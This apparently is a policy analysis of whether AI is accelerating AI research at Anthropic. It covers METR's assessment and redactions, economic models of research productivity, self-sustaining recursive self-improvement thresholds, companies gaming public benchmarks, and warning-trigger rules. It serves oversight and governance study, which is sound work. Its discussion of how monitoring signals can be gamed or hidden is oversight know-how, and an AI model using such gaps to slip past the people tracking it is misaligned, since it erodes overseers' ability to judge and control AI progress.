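METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

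METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not find that AI could do the most important parts of model training on its own.

Public scores showed little of this. In the table of quarterly gains, the frontier rose at 15.7 points a year from the end of March 2024 to the end of September 2025, and at 16.7 points a year over the next nine months, only 6% faster. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. With released models alone, progress could look steady except for a single step at Mythos.

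Less alarming explanations could account for part of the gap. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, and METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low. Anthropic also lost the lead in 2024 and regained it only in June 2026, so its models had to improve faster than the frontier to catch up. That would look like acceleration at Anthropic even if the industry's pace had not changed.

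Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, because a method that works can spread quickly, as reasoning training did. But removing the evidence leaves governments relying on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

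Still, an outside assessment is much better than a company's account alone. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risk and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of staff about their AI use was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the overall risk.

Even the November assessment came late as a warning, because METR published it about a year after the faster pace began. Some public clues came earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the assessment. Documents like this are free to read, and a safety team should check each new one for similar estimates.

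### Faster research without matching spending

Every economic signal on the list measures something developers buy, such as chips, buildings or researchers' time. If AI does more of the research, capability could accelerate without a matching acceleration in any of these purchases.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research this would take. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the Anthropic assessment. The calculation has three steps:

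1. **From capability to methods.** Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. **From methods to research work.** Better methods need both research work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not change, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3², or nine, times as much work.
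3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12. The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each step of the calculation is uncertain and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

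Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers work much faster has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ (research work)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If research work grows fourfold, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if compute also grows fourfold. After allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic probably bought, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

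If Tadepalli is right, spending is still a useful signal, but only the part that pays for experiments. Anthropic's published accounts don't separate that part from the much larger business of serving customers, so the disagreement makes little difference to what outsiders can monitor today.

A complete break would come if AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but new ideas also become harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

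The difference is larger than it looks because the effect compounds. A 5-point jump would make research about 54% more productive at 9% a point, and twice as productive at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, so we can't be sure from the estimate that the threshold is far away.

Faster progress would also make the numbers behind this warning list out of date. If the public frontier began to rise 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to September 2025, it would gain about 7.5 points in an average quarter. Nearly every quarter would then count as a jump, so the 23% base rate would be far too low, and under the cost-loss model it would make sense to prepare all the time for many more decisions. A team should therefore recalculate the base rate every quarter rather than wait for a signal to fail.

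Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast training methods are improving inside each company, how it divides its research budget among staff, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The budget breakdown would also show how much of the speed-up came from buying more compute for experiments.

### Gaming and secrecy

A signal may also fail because companies know someone is watching it. Sarma and colleagues give examples from capability tests. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a popular public ranking was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the model Meta released. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

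Financial figures are harder to distort because public companies face legal penalties for misreporting, but these companies can still change where spending appears. Soto and colleagues warn that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres, so reported capital spending could understate true investment by a growing amount. If governments tied new duties to capital spending, companies would have another reason to lease. They could also very easily stop posting revealing job adverts or hire through contractors.

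Developers have at least as strong an incentive to exaggerate. When they seek investors, they want their plans to look enormous, as with Stargate's $500 billion plan. A safety team should therefore give the most weight to evidence that is expensive to fake, such as cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and the least to announcements.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months, and the assessments that would reveal this require the developer's permission. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and, partway through the assessment, dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would at least let officials see the evidence without giving it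 to Anthropic's competitors.

### Whether a warning should trigger action automatically

Sarma and colleagues recommend using indicators to organise regular assessments, rather than as "trip wires" that lead straight to action when a threshold is crossed. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Thresholds are difficult to choose in advance, people dispute their importance once AI systems cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

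The case for fixed rules is that people under pressure can always find a reason to wait. Governments had not committed to act when AI reached the milestones that Sarma and colleagues list, so if anything that history shows what happens without a rule, and it doesn't count against having one.

Their own recommendations also include clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Both sides therefore want thresholds set in advance, but they disagree about how much should happen automatically when one is crossed.

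Anthropic's policy is a real-world test of a fixed rule. Since July 2026, it has included a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

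In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before Anthropic said publicly that it had been met.

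Delay still occurred, but the rule probably shortened it, because METR and Cotra could hold the company to a number it had published. The argument over 1.97 and 2 also shows a flaw in the rule's design. When a measure is this uncertain, a rule needs to state what happens if the estimate falls just short. For example, it could take effect when an outside evaluator judges that there is an even chance the true value has passed the threshold.

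The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* handles noisy data by fitting a trend to each series up to 2019 and simulating the range of later values that ordinary variation would produce. It counts a one-year average at or above the 80th percentile of that range as mild evidence of explosive growth, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. Unlike the common rule, this method would not trigger a warning after a tiny change. It would still produce false alarms, since about 2.4 of twelve indicators would pass the 80th percentile by chance. Most AI series are also too short for this method, because the top 5% of 15 quarters is less than one quarter.

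The cost-loss model suggests how much of the response to economic signals to automate. A warning from chip sales or chip rental prices should at most trigger a cheap, reversible step, such as asking developers about their release plans or reserving chips for a month of tests. Restricting a release is expensive enough that it should require evidence about the AI model itself. A team can write down both rules now, naming who must act and by when, and record each warning before anyone knows whether a jump will follow.
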